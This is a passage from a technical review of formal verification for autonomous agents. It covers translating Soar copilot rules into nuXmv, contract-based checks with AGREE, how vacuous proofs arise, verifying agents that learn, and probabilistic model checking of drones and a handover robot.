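For the air taxi, the group wrote a new translator for nuXmv, a symbolic model checker that accepts real numbers as well as integers. Its treatment of the copilot's take-off rule shows most of the method:

| Soar | nuXmv |
|---|---|
| `(state <s> ^name takeoff)` | `state_name = takeoff` |
| `(<s> ^flight-mode vertical)` | `state_flight-mode = vertical` |
| `(<s> ^io.input-link.flightdata <fd>)` and `(<fd> ^throttle <th> < 0.9)` | `state_io_throttle < 0.9` |
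| `(<s> ^operator <o> +)` and `(<o> ^name takeoff)` | the next value of `state_operator_name` is `takeoff` |

In Soar, names in angle brackets are placeholders, `^` introduces an attribute, and `+` marks the operator as acceptable. The translator replaces `<s>` with `state` and joins the names along each path into one long variable name. It harmlessly drops an instruction that prints the throttle reading. It also drops the `+`, so a rule that only proposed an operator now names it directly.

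The translator first collects the variables from all the rules, infers their types and lists their possible values. It then adds a control variable, `state`, which can be `start` or `run`. In `start`, the model tests whether the conditions of any rule hold, and if so it moves to `run`, where the rule takes effect. The take-off transition therefore has one condition, `state = run`, that the Soar rule does not.

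Each transition is a list of cases, and nuXmv uses the first one whose condition is true. The translator represents preferences by ordering this list, with priority operators at the top and the others at the bottom. These two levels are enough for the drone that prefers returning to continuing. But if a programmer ranks three operators, at least two share a level, and their order depends on the order in which the translator read the rules.

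The list also removes ties. Faced with a tie, Soar would reach an impasse or, if the two operators were indifferent, choose one at random. The model always takes the first case, so the checker never explores the second operator. If that operator is the dangerous one, the checker can prove a safety property that the real agent violates. The air-taxi copilot mostly follows fixed sequences and may never face such a choice, but an engineer who reused the translator for another agent would need to check whether that agent does.

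A smaller difference is at the end of the list, where the printed transition leaves `state_operator_name` unchanged if no case applies. When the throttle reaches 0.9, Soar withdraws the take-off proposal, but the model keeps the name `takeoff` until another rule replaces it. A property that refers to the current operator could therefore evaluate differently in the model than in Soar.

### An air-taxi copilot and its pilot

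Bhattacharyya and colleagues based the copilot's duties on Crew Resource Management, the teamwork training that airline crews receive. The copilot waits for an acknowledgement when it tells the pilot something, and the pilot makes the final decision. They ran the copilot in the X-Plane flight simulator with a model of the AW609, an aircraft with tilting rotors, and studied two situations.

In the first scenario, tall buildings make the GPS position unreliable. The copilot compares it with positions from a lidar, which measures distances with a laser, and from an inertial unit, which tracks the aircraft's motion. It reports the discrepancy and its best estimate of the true position, and the pilot agrees or disagrees that the GPS is at fault. In the second, the pilot notices a damaged vehicle blocking the landing pad and aborts the landing. The copilot reminds the pilot about the GPS, works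 out routes to other landing sites, and presents the best one with the reasons for choosing it. The pilot accepts it or asks for alternatives.

#### Contracts for the pilot and the copilot

The group described the team in AADL, a standard language for the components of a system and the connections between them. The model contains the pilot, the copilot, the three position sensors and a sensor that detects weight on the wheels. For component-wise checking with AGREE, a tool that works with AADL, the engineer gives each component a contract that states its assumptions and guarantees. AGREE then tries to prove properties of the whole team using only the contracts, not the copilot's program.

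Under one rule in the copilot's contract, the active sensor stays the same unless the pilot agrees that it is unreliable and a reliable one is available. The pilot's contract requires the pilot to answer "agree" or "disagree" one step after the copilot reports that a sensor is unreliable.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can impose a contract on a person. They use the contract to record the behaviour they expect, which simulator trials can test. The display can enforce some of this behaviour, for example by greying out the "abort landing" button when the aircraft is not landing.

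AGREE proved the properties the group wanted of the team. One is that the active sensor does not change if the pilot disagrees with a warning. Another is that there is never exactly one reliable sensor. This follows from the definition, which counts a sensor as reliable if its position is close to that of at least one other sensor. Closeness is mutual, so reliable sensors come in twos or threes. However, if two sensors have the same error, the copilot will classify both as reliable and tell the pilot to distrust the third, even though the third is correct.

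A third property covers the dangerous case where the aircraft is relying on an unreliable sensor. AGREE proved that this happens only if the pilot disagreed with the warning, the sensor has just become unreliable, or there was no reliable alternative one step earlier. The proof assumes that the pilot always answers.

#### Fifty queries

The group used the translator and nuXmv to check whether the Soar program does what the copilot's contract requires, which the contracts had not established. They ran 24 queries for the unreliable sensor and 26 for the aborted landing. Some tested whether the aircraft eventually climbs above 10,000 or whether the throttle always stays at or below 1.0. Others tested whether the copilot responds to an event, for example by marking the GPS as unreliable when its error exceeds the limit.

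Queries took between 6 and 67 "steps of execution" for the first scenario and between 44 and 140 for the second. Bhattacharyya and colleagues do not describe these as counterexample lengths, so they are better read as a rough guide to how far into a flight the queries reached.

The group gave the translated copilot an input template based on X-Plane that included the relationship between throttle and altitude. When they removed the template, nuXmv returned counterexamples. In one, the throttle reached its maximum and the aircraft stayed on the ground. In another, the sensors went wrong and recovered before the copilot had diagnosed the fault. The first would need something like an engine failure. The second is quite likely among tall buildings, where a GPS signal can come and go, so a proof that excludes it leaves out a realistic situation.

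### Nine errors

The checks and simulations together exposed nine errors:

| Where the error was | Number | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The copilot's design | 5 | It had no rule for the pilot's answer to a warning, no rule for a throttle of exactly 0.9, and no rule for the pilot's choice after an aborted landing. It never reset the abort command. It did not check that a replacement sensor was reliable. |
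| The translation | 2 | The translator included an internal Soar marker that the model did not need, and it declared some real-valued variables as integers. |
| The copilot's contract | 1 | Misplaced parentheses changed the rule for recommending a sensor. |
| The pilot's contract | 1 | The pilot chose a landing site one step too late. |

The throttle error is easy to make. One condition covered readings below 0.9 and another covered readings above it, so neither applied at exactly 0.9, and the throttle went past its maximum of 1.0. A simulated flight reveals the error only if the throttle happens to stop at exactly 0.9.

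The missing check on the replacement sensor is more serious because a proof did not reveal it. The team's contract allows the copilot to switch only to a reliable sensor. The Soar program did not represent a recommended sensor, because the group had developed the program and the contracts in parallel, so they translated the requirement into the nearest property that nuXmv could test. Under that property, the copilot does not change sensors until one is faulty and the pilot agrees. nuXmv proved this property, and AGREE had also proved its properties of the team. Yet the program broke the contract on which AGREE's proofs relied, because the nuXmv property did not require the new sensor to be reliable.

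The group found the discrepancy when they compared the two sets of requirements. They propose deriving the agent's interface and properties directly from the contracts. Until a project does that, someone has to identify the property that covers each contract clause.

#### When everything proves

The integer error is the most important. Because Soar does not declare types, the translator gave some variables, including the air brake, the wrong type. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report that they could then prove every property that should have failed. They noticed the error because the proofs finished immediately.

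They don't explain the mechanism, but the form of the model suggests one. In nuXmv, a transition is a condition that the present and next values must satisfy together. If a rule sets the air brake to 0.5 but the translator has declared the air brake as an integer, no value satisfies the condition and the model has no next state. A temporal formula has to hold on every endless run of the model, so if there are no endless runs, every formula holds, including both "the aircraft eventually lands" and "the aircraft never lands".

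This is worse than the trivially true properties of the Gwendolen agent, where one condition never occurred and one formula lost its force. Here, a single wrong declaration can invalidate all fifty results at once. The first defence is a formula that cannot be true on any run:

`G false`

The check should fail. If nuXmv proves it, the model has no endless runs, and every other proof is worthless.

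Passing this test is not enough. If the model gets stuck only when the air brake comes out on the approach, the runs in which the aircraft never lands survive. `G false` then fails, as it should, but every property about landing still holds trivially. The engineer therefore also needs a check for each operator, such as

`G ¬(operator = land)`

This should fail too, and the counterexample should be a plausible flight in which the copilot selects that operator. The study's reachability queries cannot replace this check, because they have the form "eventually q", which an empty model satisfies.

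The engineer can also plant an error in the model and repeat the check, for example by deleting the condition that the pilot must agree before the copilot changes sensors. If the model checker still proves the property, something is wrong with the property, the model or the translation.

### Does the model behave like the agent?

Even a model that passes these tests may differ from the agent. If the model allows behaviour that the agent lacks, the checker may return a false alarm, as it may with an abstraction. Omitting some of the agent's behaviour may lead the checker to prove a safety property that the agent violates, with no counterexample to replay. A translator for safety properties should therefore allow extra behaviour in the model rather than risk leaving some out.

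The most convincing evidence that a translator loses nothing from the agent would be a proof. In *Assuring Intelligent Systems*, Carvalho, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2021) prove that a translation from Soar rules to timed automata is correct. Such a proof needs an exact definition of how each language executes, and Soar's developers did not supply one for Soar. ACT-R, another cognitive architecture, had the same problem, so Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski (2019) wrote a formal model of how it operates before translating agents into timed automata. The approach is common in other fields. For example, *Model Checking Probabilistic Multiparty Session Types* (2026) defines how the relevant part of the PRISM language executes before proving that a translation of communication protocols into PRISM is correct.

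A proof of this kind covers the translation as defined on paper, for the part of Soar that the definitions include. It would not have caught the integer error if the translator's programmer had departed from the definition. To complement the proof, an engineer can run the agent and the model on the same recorded readings from a thousand simulated flights and compare the selected operator at every step. This covers only those flights, but it tests the actual translator and Soar program, and it would probably reveal the missing withdrawal of the take-off operator on the first flight.

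Translating by hand is no safer. In *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*, Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues (2026) wrote agents for three small tasks in both Soar and ACT-R, then translated them by hand into nuXmv's language. In one task, the agent measures out a volume of water, such as 2 litres, with a 3-litre and a 5-litre jug. Even for tasks this small, they found the work "tedious and error-prone". They did not run automated verification on the results. They plan a compiler that would generate the Soar agent, the ACT-R agent and the nuXmv model from one description, although a compiler error could still make an agent and its model differ.

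### Agents that learn after the check

Everything so far assumes that the rules stay the same. Soar can learn in two ways that matter here. Chunking creates new rules. When the agent resolves an impasse, Soar summarises the reasoning as a rule and immediately adds it to the agent's memory, according to the *Procedural Knowledge Learning* chapter of the Soar manual. The next time a similar situation arises, the agent acts without repeating that reasoning. Reinforcement learning leaves the rules in place and adjusts numerical preferences between operators according to rewards.

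As with the agents that learned on a network, a proof about the original rules covers neither kind of change. *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents* also notes that systems like this agent cannot diagnose conflicts between their rules, either at design time or after they have adapted.

#### A drone that learns how long to wait

Neogi and colleagues studied a simulated drone that loses its radio link. Its instructions depended on how densely populated the area below was. One instruction, for lightly to densely populated areas, required it to wait one minute for the link and then return to base. Another, for lightly populated areas, required it to wait eight minutes. Both applied over lightly populated areas, so the drone reached an impasse there.

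The drone also learned to use two-minute and four-minute timers, and to prefer the shorter ones. One learned rule ranks the two-minute timer above the four-minute timer when the drone could start either. Neogi and colleagues interpret this as learning to check the ground below more often, because the drone was uncertain about when it would reach a populated area.

They then translated the rules, including the learned ones, and checked them in Uppaal. Over 100 runs on a laptop, Uppaal took an average of 1.21 seconds to verify that ties between operators occur, and 20.85 seconds to verify that the drone resolves them with the best learned solution. The first check rules out the possibility that the second property holds only because ties never occur.

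The limit on this learning was that the drone should not spend more than a minute over a populated area without a link. None of the six requirements that the group lists states the limit directly. The nearest one makes the drone turn round in an emergency, such as when a one-minute timer has expired over a populated area. Suppose that the drone starts a two-minute timer and reaches the edge of a town 30 seconds later. Unless another rule intervenes, it will be over the town for 90 seconds before the timer expires. A more direct property would be

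`G ((linkLost ∧ overTown) → F≤60s (¬linkLost ∨ ¬overTown))`

This requires the drone to regain its link or leave the town within a minute, whichever timers it has learned to use.

Carvalho and colleagues note that the approach does not depend on how the agent learned its rules. A rule the agent learns through chunking has the same form as one a person wrote, so the same translator can process both. This is an advantage over a neural network, whose training produces no rules to translate.

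The timing of the check still matters because Soar adds a chunk immediately, and a 21-second check would use up a third of the minute that the drone is allowed over a town. It would be safer for the agent to learn offline and for engineers to verify the new rules before loading them into the operational agent. However, the agent could not then use a lesson on the flight where it learned it.

#### A copilot that learns when to warn

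Another option is to restrict what the agent may learn. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) extends the air-taxi copilot so that it learns when a pilot wants to hear about sensor errors. The design divides errors into four ranges. The copilot never warns in the normal range and always warns in the safety range. In the two ranges between, level 1 and level 2, it learns from the pilot's reactions, separately for each sensor, with agreement with a warning counting as a reward and disagreement as a punishment.

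The contracts cover the two fixed ranges and the exchange of messages between pilot and copilot, but not the learning. The group tested the learning in simulation, where a scripted pilot gave +1 for a decision that matched the script and −1 for one that did not.

They also removed the assumption on which the 2021 proof depended, that the pilot always answers. They used AMASE, an extension of AGREE that adds faults to the model, to represent a pilot who doesn't respond. Two team properties failed. The first was simply that the pilot responds. The second was the property about relying on an unreliable sensor, and its counterexample has two steps:

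| Step | Active sensor | Its error | Reliable alternative | Pilot's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensor 1, unreliable | Level 1 | Available | None |
| 1 | Sensor 1, unreliable | Level 2 | Available | None |

The error grows and the copilot keeps using the bad sensor because it is waiting for permission. The new copilot can switch sensors by itself if the pilot does not answer within five seconds, and the simulations included flights without pilot input. But the description appears to limit the automatic switch to errors in the safety range. If so, it would not help in this counterexample, where the error never reaches that range.

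The evidence that the copilot learned the right preferences is mixed. Ganeriwala and colleagues list a pilot who wants warnings about level 1 errors from the lidar but not from the inertial unit. They also describe a scripted pilot who wants warnings only from level 2 upwards. The scores they quote for warning about small errors are −1.00 for the lidar and 0.95 for the inertial unit. These scores are the reverse of the listed preferences, and the inertial unit's score also contradicts the script. The copilot clearly learned something, but I can't tell from these figures whether it learned what the pilot wanted.

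Davis reports in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* that the project proved each of its requirements again after adding a function that learns the pilot's preferred warning threshold. The 2021 translator had two levels of priority, so it could not have represented numerical preferences such as 0.95. Ganeriwala and colleagues, in their work on the common model, summarise a 2025 companion study that translates a Soar agent's reinforcement-learning components into nuXmv along with its rules.

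An engineer can avoid repeating the proof each time this copilot learns something. The copilot has three sensors with two learned ranges each, so learning settles six yes-or-no decisions about whether to warn, with 64 possible results. The engineer can leave all six decisions open in the model, even letting them change from one step to the next, and have the checker try every combination. A safety property that holds in this model holds whatever the copilot learns, provided that learning can affect nothing else.

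Some of the 64 results may be safe but undesirable. Ganeriwala and colleagues list GPS preferences that include a warning at level 1 but none at level 2, so the copilot would stop warning the pilot as the error grew. A pilot may have a reason to want that, but an engineer could reasonably require a copilot that warns about a small error to warn about a larger one too. That rule can be checked against the six learned decisions before each flight, without a model checker.

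## Modelling sensors, distance and chance

The template that linked the air-taxi copilot's throttle to its altitude was part of the environment model, which represents sensors, other traffic, weather and people. Modellers have to decide how much physics to include in it, and their choice affects which properties a checker can test and which of the agent's decisions it reaches.

### Alerts or distances

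The simplest environment model contains no physics. In the first models of the Liverpool aircraft, for example, alerts could arrive at any time. Webster and colleagues call such a model implicit because it represents only the messages that reach the agent.

This approach checks decisions very thoroughly. If the sensor's report is a single bit (intruder or no intruder), the checker tries both values at every poll and so reaches every plan that depends on the bit. Some of the resulting sequences are absurd and can cause false alarms, but a safety property that holds for all of them holds for any traffic the sensor could report. A model of this kind was enough to expose the old fuel reading.

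However, it cannot express "500 feet". An engineer can give the sensor an alert called `alert500` and prove that the agent responds to it, as the group did, but the number is only part of the name, and the proof would be the same for an alert called `alert50`. Whether the response keeps two aircraft 500 feet apart depends on their speeds and headings and on how quickly one of them can turn.

An explicit model contains those quantities, but it may leave some of the agent's decisions unchecked. If the modelled intruder flies past a mile to the left, the head-on alert never comes on, the checker never reaches the avoidance plans, and every property about them is trivially true. A more realistic model can therefore give a less general result. Webster and colleagues also point out that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of model, since an alert could include a heading, then a speed,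 then another decimal place. They suggest using several models at different levels of detail.

Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation*, list nine steps for doing this, which come down to four:

1. Check the agent against free inputs, meaning alerts that can come and go at any time.
2. Where a property mentions a physical quantity, build an explicit model that contains the quantities it needs, with values taken from a flight simulator.
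3. Run the same scenario in the model and the simulator, and compare a number that both produce.
4. Correct the model and repeat the check, because the first proof applied only to the uncorrected model.

### The 500-foot experiment

The group followed these steps for a rule that an aircraft must not fly closer than 500 feet to any person, vessel, vehicle or structure. This is a low-flying rule in the Rules of the Air. The rule about other aircraft forbids only flying close enough to risk a collision, and the group assumed that a safe distance would be at least 500 feet.

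They began with a recorded encounter in the flight simulator. The unmanned aircraft flew straight towards a waypoint while a single intruder approached it head-on. Both kept a constant altitude, and the intruder never changed course. At 20,000 feet the sensor reported the intruder, the agent entered its avoidance phase, and the aircraft turned right. Once the intruder was out of range, the agent went back to cruising and the aircraft turned left to rejoin its route.

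From the recording, the group took the headings before, between and after the two turns, and the time between the turns. They then wrote a small model of the airspace in Java, with a heading, speed, latitude and longitude for the aircraft, and reduced the agent to the plans it needed for avoidance. The property was

`G ¬B separationUnsafe`

The agent acquires this belief if and only if the modelled distance falls below 500 feet. The belief therefore matches the true distance, but only because the environment model supplies that distance.

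With the detection range fixed at 20,000 feet, nothing could vary, so AJPF followed a single run. The group then let the range take any whole number of metres from 5,096 to 6,096 (about 16,700 to 20,000 feet). AJPF treated each of the 1,001 values as a separate branch, and the property held on all of them.

#### The missing 309 feet

Next they compared the model with the simulator, using the smallest distance between the two aircraft when the detection range was 20,000 feet.

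| Version | How the aircraft turns | Minimum separation |
|---|---|---|
| First model | Instantly | 1,129 feet |
| Corrected model | At 0.83 degrees per second | 929 feet |
| Flight simulator | Gradually, after rolling into the turn | 820 feet |

The first model overstated the separation by 309 feet, partly because the aircraft in it switched instantly from a heading of 0 degrees to one of 10.6 degrees. At the 0.83 degrees per second measured in the simulator, that turn takes about 13 seconds, and the aircraft moves sideways more slowly until the turn is complete. Adding the turn rate removed 200 feet of the error. Webster and colleagues suggest that the remaining 109 feet may come from the time the aircraft takes to roll, which they left out because of project constraints. They repeated the check on the corrected model, and the property still held at every range.

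The remaining error is in the dangerous direction, because the model has the aircraft passing farther apart than the simulator does. In the group's first model, the separation at the shortest range was 944 feet, or 5.6% of the range. That is the same proportion as at 20,000 feet, as expected if the aircraft turns instantly and then flies straight. A gradual turn should reduce the separation by about the same 200 feet at any range, which gives roughly 744 feet for the corrected model at the shortest range. If the unexplained 109 feet is also constant, the simulator would give about 635 feet, still above the limit.

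By the same estimate, a sensor with a range of 13,000 feet would give a separation of about 534 feet in the corrected model but 425 feet in the simulator. The checker would then prove that the aircraft stays at least 500 feet away when in the simulator it does not. A simple precaution is to add the known error of 109 feet to the limit and prove a separation of 609 feet.

#### What the 1,001 runs cover

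All 1,001 runs are the same encounter with a different detection range. Each has one intruder, which always flies at the same speed and never approaches from the side, climbs or turns. The sensor is a placeholder that never fails or gives a false reading, and it reports any aircraft within range, whether or not the two are on a collision course. Webster and colleagues accept that a reader might see the single run as equivalent to a test, but reply that the checker examines every state in the run against a formal property. This makes the test very careful but does not add to the number of encounters it covers.

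The metre steps were also finer than they needed to be. In the first model, one metre of range changes the separation by about 0.2 feet. Steps of 100 metres would have needed 11 runs, and the group could have combined those with ten speeds and ten headings in 1,100 runs. They do propose varying the intruder's starting point, speed and heading, which would make the checks take longer.

Time steps can be too coarse to capture a close pass. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 160 knots each close the distance by about 540 feet every second. If a model updates their positions once a second, they can pass 450 feet apart halfway between two updates and be about 525 feet apart at both updates. The checker would then miss a violation of a 500-foot minimum separation.

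In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) describe the general problem: a guarantee about a model holds for the real system only if the assumptions connecting the two are true. They collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control, verification and runtime assurance of physical systems, and found that those about sensing and perception were often underspecified. A useful assumption is one that a trial could refute, such as "the sensor reports every aircraft within 5,096 metres" or "the aircraft turns at 0.83 degrees per second or faster". Li and colleagues excluded statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably", because nothing would count as a violation.

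Some assumptions can also be tested during operation. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) describes a runtime monitor that checks whether the design assumptions still hold. The monitor let the system keep its safety property in a wider range of environments than those assumptions covered.

### A sensor that misses some intruders

No real sensor detects every aircraft. An engineer can let the modelled sensor miss intruders freely, but then every property that depends on detection fails, and the counterexample is a sensor that never detects anything. The engineer usually wants to know how often a property fails, which probabilistic model checking calculates by attaching probabilities to transitions.

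Suppose that a sensor scans the sky at intervals and has three chances to detect an intruder before it is too late to turn. Each scan detects the intruder with probability 0.95. The model has one state for each number of scans left, plus "detected" and "too late". Let p₁ be the probability of detection with one scan left, p₂ with two and p₃ with three. The checker works backwards:

- p₁ = 0.95
- p₂ = 0.95 + 0.05 × p₁ = 0.9975
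- p₃ = 0.95 + 0.05 × p₂ = 0.999875

Each line adds the chance of success on this scan to the chance of missing and succeeding later. A real model can have millions of states, each with its own equation, and the checker solves the equations together. A model in which every choice has a probability is a Markov chain.

If the intruder's speed is unknown, there may be one, two or three scans, and the engineer may have no basis for giving each case a probability. A Markov decision process can leave that choice open while assigning probabilities to others. The checker then returns the lowest and highest values that the open choices allow, here 0.95 for one scan and 0.999875 for three.

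The calculation assumes that scans are independent. A small grey aircraft against a grey cloud may be just as hard to detect on the third scan as on the first, and a neural network that reads camera images can repeat its mistake when the images are alike. In the extreme case, the sensor detects an intruder on the first scan or not at all, and the probability of detection stays at 0.95 regardless of the number of scans. The system then misses one intruder in 20 instead of one in 8,000. Model checking cannot establish which assumption is right, so sensor trials need to record whether misses come in runs.

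#### Ninety-five per cent becomes eighty-seven

Webster and colleagues tried this on their early model of the aircraft, using the probabilistic model checker PRISM. With a perfect sensor, the head-on, aerodrome and taxi rules all held with probability 1. They then changed the agent's response to an approaching aircraft so that it entered the avoidance state with probability 0.95 and carried on as normal with probability 0.05. In PRISM, the question is

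`P=? [ G (approaching → state = emergencyAvoid) ]`

which asks for the probability that the rule holds throughout a run. The answer was 0.867.

They don't explain why the figure is lower than 0.95, but the G is probably responsible. A run can contain several intruders, and missing one breaks the rule for the whole run. The probability of detecting both of two intruders is 0.95², or about 0.90, and the probability of detecting all of three is about 0.86. If this is the reason, the result depends on how much traffic the model generates as well as on the sensor. An engineer who quotes it should say how many encounters it covers.

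They modelled missed intruders but not false alarms, which they considered less of a problem for this rule. However, a false alarm near an aerodrome could make an aircraft turn right to avoid an intruder that isn't there, violating a different rule that requires it to turn left.

Regulators also set numerical limits, which is a reason to calculate such probabilities. Webster and colleagues give the example of a limit of one potentially catastrophic single failure per billion flying hours. Suppose that an aircraft meets a head-on intruder once every 1,000 hours and its sensor fails to detect 5% of them, or one every 20,000 hours. The sensor could meet the limit only if no more than one in 50,000 of those missed detections caused harm.

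Probabilistic checks usually supplement non-probabilistic ones. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes an inspection robot whose logic and timing were checked exhaustively with other tools. A separate PRISM model adds what those tools leave out: the chance of the robot straying into a forbidden zone, bursts of radiation, and battery drain as it moves between waypoints.

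### A drone that searches for and collects objects

*Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (Hoffmann, Ireland and colleagues, 2016) models a complete drone mission. The drone takes off, checks its systems and searches an arena for a known number of objects. When it finds an object, it hovers above, descends, grabs the object, carries it to a drop site and resumes the search. The drone may drop an object on the way to the site and have to retrieve it. It returns to base to recharge when its battery is low, abandons the mission when time runs out, and makes an emergency landing if an internal fault occurs.

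A state records the drone's mode, its position, the place where it broke off the search, the battery charge, the time, and the number of objects still to find. The drone gives each available action a weight and takes the action with the largest. During the search, for example, "continue" has weight 1 while the charge is above a threshold, and "return to base" has weight 1 otherwise. No two available actions can have equal weights, so the model branches on chance events, such as whether there is an object in the next square, but never on the drone's decisions.

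Hoffmann and colleagues simulated individual actions, such as positioning the drone over an object, instead of modelling the flight physics in PRISM. They used the simulations to set how much time and charge each action takes in the PRISM model. Because PRISM stored time in whole seconds, they rounded each duration both down and up and allowed either value, so the results are ranges.

The model had 35,649,503 states for two objects and a limit of 500 seconds, and 116,191,709 states for three objects and 900 seconds. PRISM took 488 seconds to build the larger model and between 298 and 813 seconds to check a property, on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. In the larger model, the probability that the drone completed the mission was between 0.679 and 0.761, that it finished the search without finding everything between 0.181 and 0.262, and that it made an emergency landing between 0.055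 and 0.063. It almost never ran out of time. An engineer improving this drone should therefore start with the search pattern, since missed objects cause well over twice as many failures as emergency landings do.

Simulating 10,000 complete missions would have taken more than two weeks, and Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that PRISM is far more efficient than simulation. PRISM is certainly faster, but its bounds on the success rate are eight percentage points apart, whereas 10,000 runs would estimate the rate to within about one point. PRISM's speed is most useful early in a design, when an engineer wants to compare several decision rules in an afternoon and needs to detect only large differences.

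#### Do the bounds contain the simulated result?

*A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle* (Ireland, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2016) tests the approach with a detailed simulation of the drone, including its four rotors, camera and grabbing arm, in a laboratory space measuring 4 by 7 by 3 metres. The paper compares the results of 2,000 runs, each with two objects in random places, with PRISM's bounds for the same mission.

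| Quantity | PRISM's lower bound | PRISM's upper bound | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful missions | 66.1% | 89.1% | 87.5% |
| Missions with a rotor fault | 1.8% | 4.1% | 3.35% |
| Average mission time | 101.3 seconds | 223.7 seconds | 137.2 seconds |

All three simulated values fall within PRISM's bounds, but the bounds are so wide that this is a weak test. The paper gives the simulated success rate as "almost 80%" in its text and 87.5% in its table, and both are within the bounds. The simulation used a 1% chance of a rotor fault per minute, which over an average mission of 137 seconds should produce a fault in about 2.3% of missions, rather than the reported 3.35%. Both of these figures are also within the bounds, so the comparison could not have revealed an error of that size.

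Ireland and colleagues suspect that rounding time makes the bounds loose. Grabbing an object took 0.01 seconds in simulation, which became either 0 or 1 second in PRISM. With a duration of 0, the model can repeat some actions without time passing, which the simulated drone cannot do. Measuring time in tenths of a second would help, but could multiply the number of states by ten.

The simulation was more useful for explaining failures. For example, the drone ignored anything within 25 centimetres of the drop site so that it would not collect the same object twice. If an object started there, the drone never counted it, searched the rest of the arena and reported failure, even though every object ended up in the right place. The camera could also miss objects in the corners. Early runs produced events that the drone had no response to, so the team added modes to handle them, including one for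 finding a dropped object.

The simulation assumes that sensors are perfect, there are no draughts, the drone detects its faults instantly, and a 400-gram object does not change how a 1.5-kilogram drone flies. Agreement between PRISM and the simulation is therefore evidence that the PRISM model summarises the simulation fairly, not that either resembles a real drone. The team was preparing laboratory flights, which would be needed to test that resemblance.

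### When the model and the machine disagree

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) examined a robot handing objects to people, using PRISM, simulation, and experiments with the real robot and volunteers. The robot holds out an object and releases it once its sensors indicate that the person is looking at it, has a hand in the right place and is pulling. One requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed.

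The PRISM model gave a success rate of more than 99.999%, which met the requirement. But the model left out the possibility that the robot would drop the object before the person could take it. This sometimes happened in the first simulations, where only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded. The team then had the real robot pick up and carry the object 100 times. It dropped the object only three times, so the simulated grip was much too weak. Ten volunteers then attempted ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded.

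The real robot therefore did not meet a requirement that the formal model had met. It succeeded in 88 of 100 attempts, so its true success rate is probably between 80% and 93%, and chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

The causes of failure are more informative than the totals. Of the 12 failed handovers, seven occurred because the pressure sensing did not register a gentle pull, three because the robot lost track of the hand, and two because it dropped the object. The first simulation had none of the sensor failures and far too many drops. Its success rate of 80% was close to the real 88% only because one error partly offset the other. An engineer who compared only the totals might have accepted the simulation and tried to improve the grip, which would have left most of the failures in place.

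The team adjusted the simulator to match the observed causes, and 87.8% of 500 new runs succeeded. They then revised the PRISM model, which also agreed closely with the trials. They acknowledge that the overall success rate makes the simulator look slightly more accurate than it is, because the individual failure rates have larger errors. Some agreement is also expected, because the models were compared with the same trials that supplied their failure rates. A stronger test would predict the success rate of new volunteers before they try the task, preferably people with less practice than the original ten, who had each first trained until they completed three handovers in a row.

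## Checking vehicles, software modules and operators that act at the same time

Six vehicles with ten states each have a million (10⁶) joint states. If each vehicle can also have one message in transit to each of the others, the 30 channels, each either empty or full, multiply the total by 2³⁰, to about 10¹⁵. A timer on each vehicle that counts from 0 to 9 multiplies it by another million. A checker usually reaches only a small part of these states, but even that part can be too large to search.

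The order of events matters too. Suppose two drones are searching an area divided into cells and share a map of the cells each has claimed. To move, a drone reads the map, picks a free cell and broadcasts its claim. The two drones can interleave these three steps in 20 ways. In 18 of them, each drone reads the map before the other's claim arrives, so both may pick the same cell. The other two, in which one drone finishes before the other starts, are safe.

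Tests can easily miss errors that occur only when two drones claim a cell at the same time. A drone that takes five seconds to cross a cell may need only a tenth of a second to claim the next one, so two claims rarely overlap. A model checker tries every order of steps, but six drones can interleave their steps in about 137 billion ways.

### A search team seen from one drone

Sirigineedi, Tsourdos and colleagues (2010), in *Modelling and Verification of Multiple UAV Mission Using SMV*, checked a mission of this kind with SMV, an ancestor of nuXmv. The drones search for targets and threats in a square 2 kilometres across, divided into 400 cells. Each drone moves to the cell straight ahead unless that cell contains a threat or another drone has claimed it, in which case it tries four other neighbouring cells in a fixed order. Every path between cells begins and ends with the drone pointing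 north or south, so the model needs only two headings.

The model describes only one drone in full. Each of the five neighbouring cells has two yes/no variables, one for a threat and one for a teammate's claim, and SMV may give these ten variables any values at each step. This gives 400 × 2 × 2¹⁰ = 819,200 combinations of cell, heading and inputs. Six drones modelled in full would have about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ combinations of cell and heading alone.

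One of the properties was, in slightly shortened form:

`AG ((threatAhead ∨ claimedAhead) → ¬(choice = ahead))`

In CTL, AG means "always, on all futures". SMV proved this property and others, such as "the drone flies straight on if the cell ahead is free", in under a tenth of a second. Because the teammates' claims can take any values, the result holds for any number of teammates.

SMV also found a violation of the requirement that the drone can choose one of the five cells at every step. If all five contain threats, the drone has no rule to follow. Sirigineedi and colleagues reproduced this deadlock in a simulation. One possible repair is to have the drone circle in its current cell, provided that the other drones treat that cell as taken. The circle would fit inside the 100-metre cell because the drone's minimum turning radius is 25 metres.

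The proof does not show that two drones never pick the same cell. In the model, messages arrive instantly, without errors and at any range, and the drone has its teammates' claims before it chooses. Two drones that read the map at the same moment could each satisfy the property and still collide. The group left concurrency and whether the team covers the whole area to future work. Coverage needs a different model, because in this one teammates' claims can take any values and could block a drone forever.

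Choi, Kim and Tsourdos (2015), in *Verification of heterogeneous multi-agent system using MCMAS*, put several kinds of vehicle into one model. They used MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems, in three case studies of a convoy mission with progressively larger teams. The project's largest scenario had a ground control station, two unmanned aircraft and four ground vehicles, and allowed for failed vehicles and relayed messages. The researchers used results from the smaller models to revise the decision rules before adding more vehicles. Building up a team model this way is sensible because, if a property holds for three vehicles and fails for four, the new vehicle and its messages are the first things to check.

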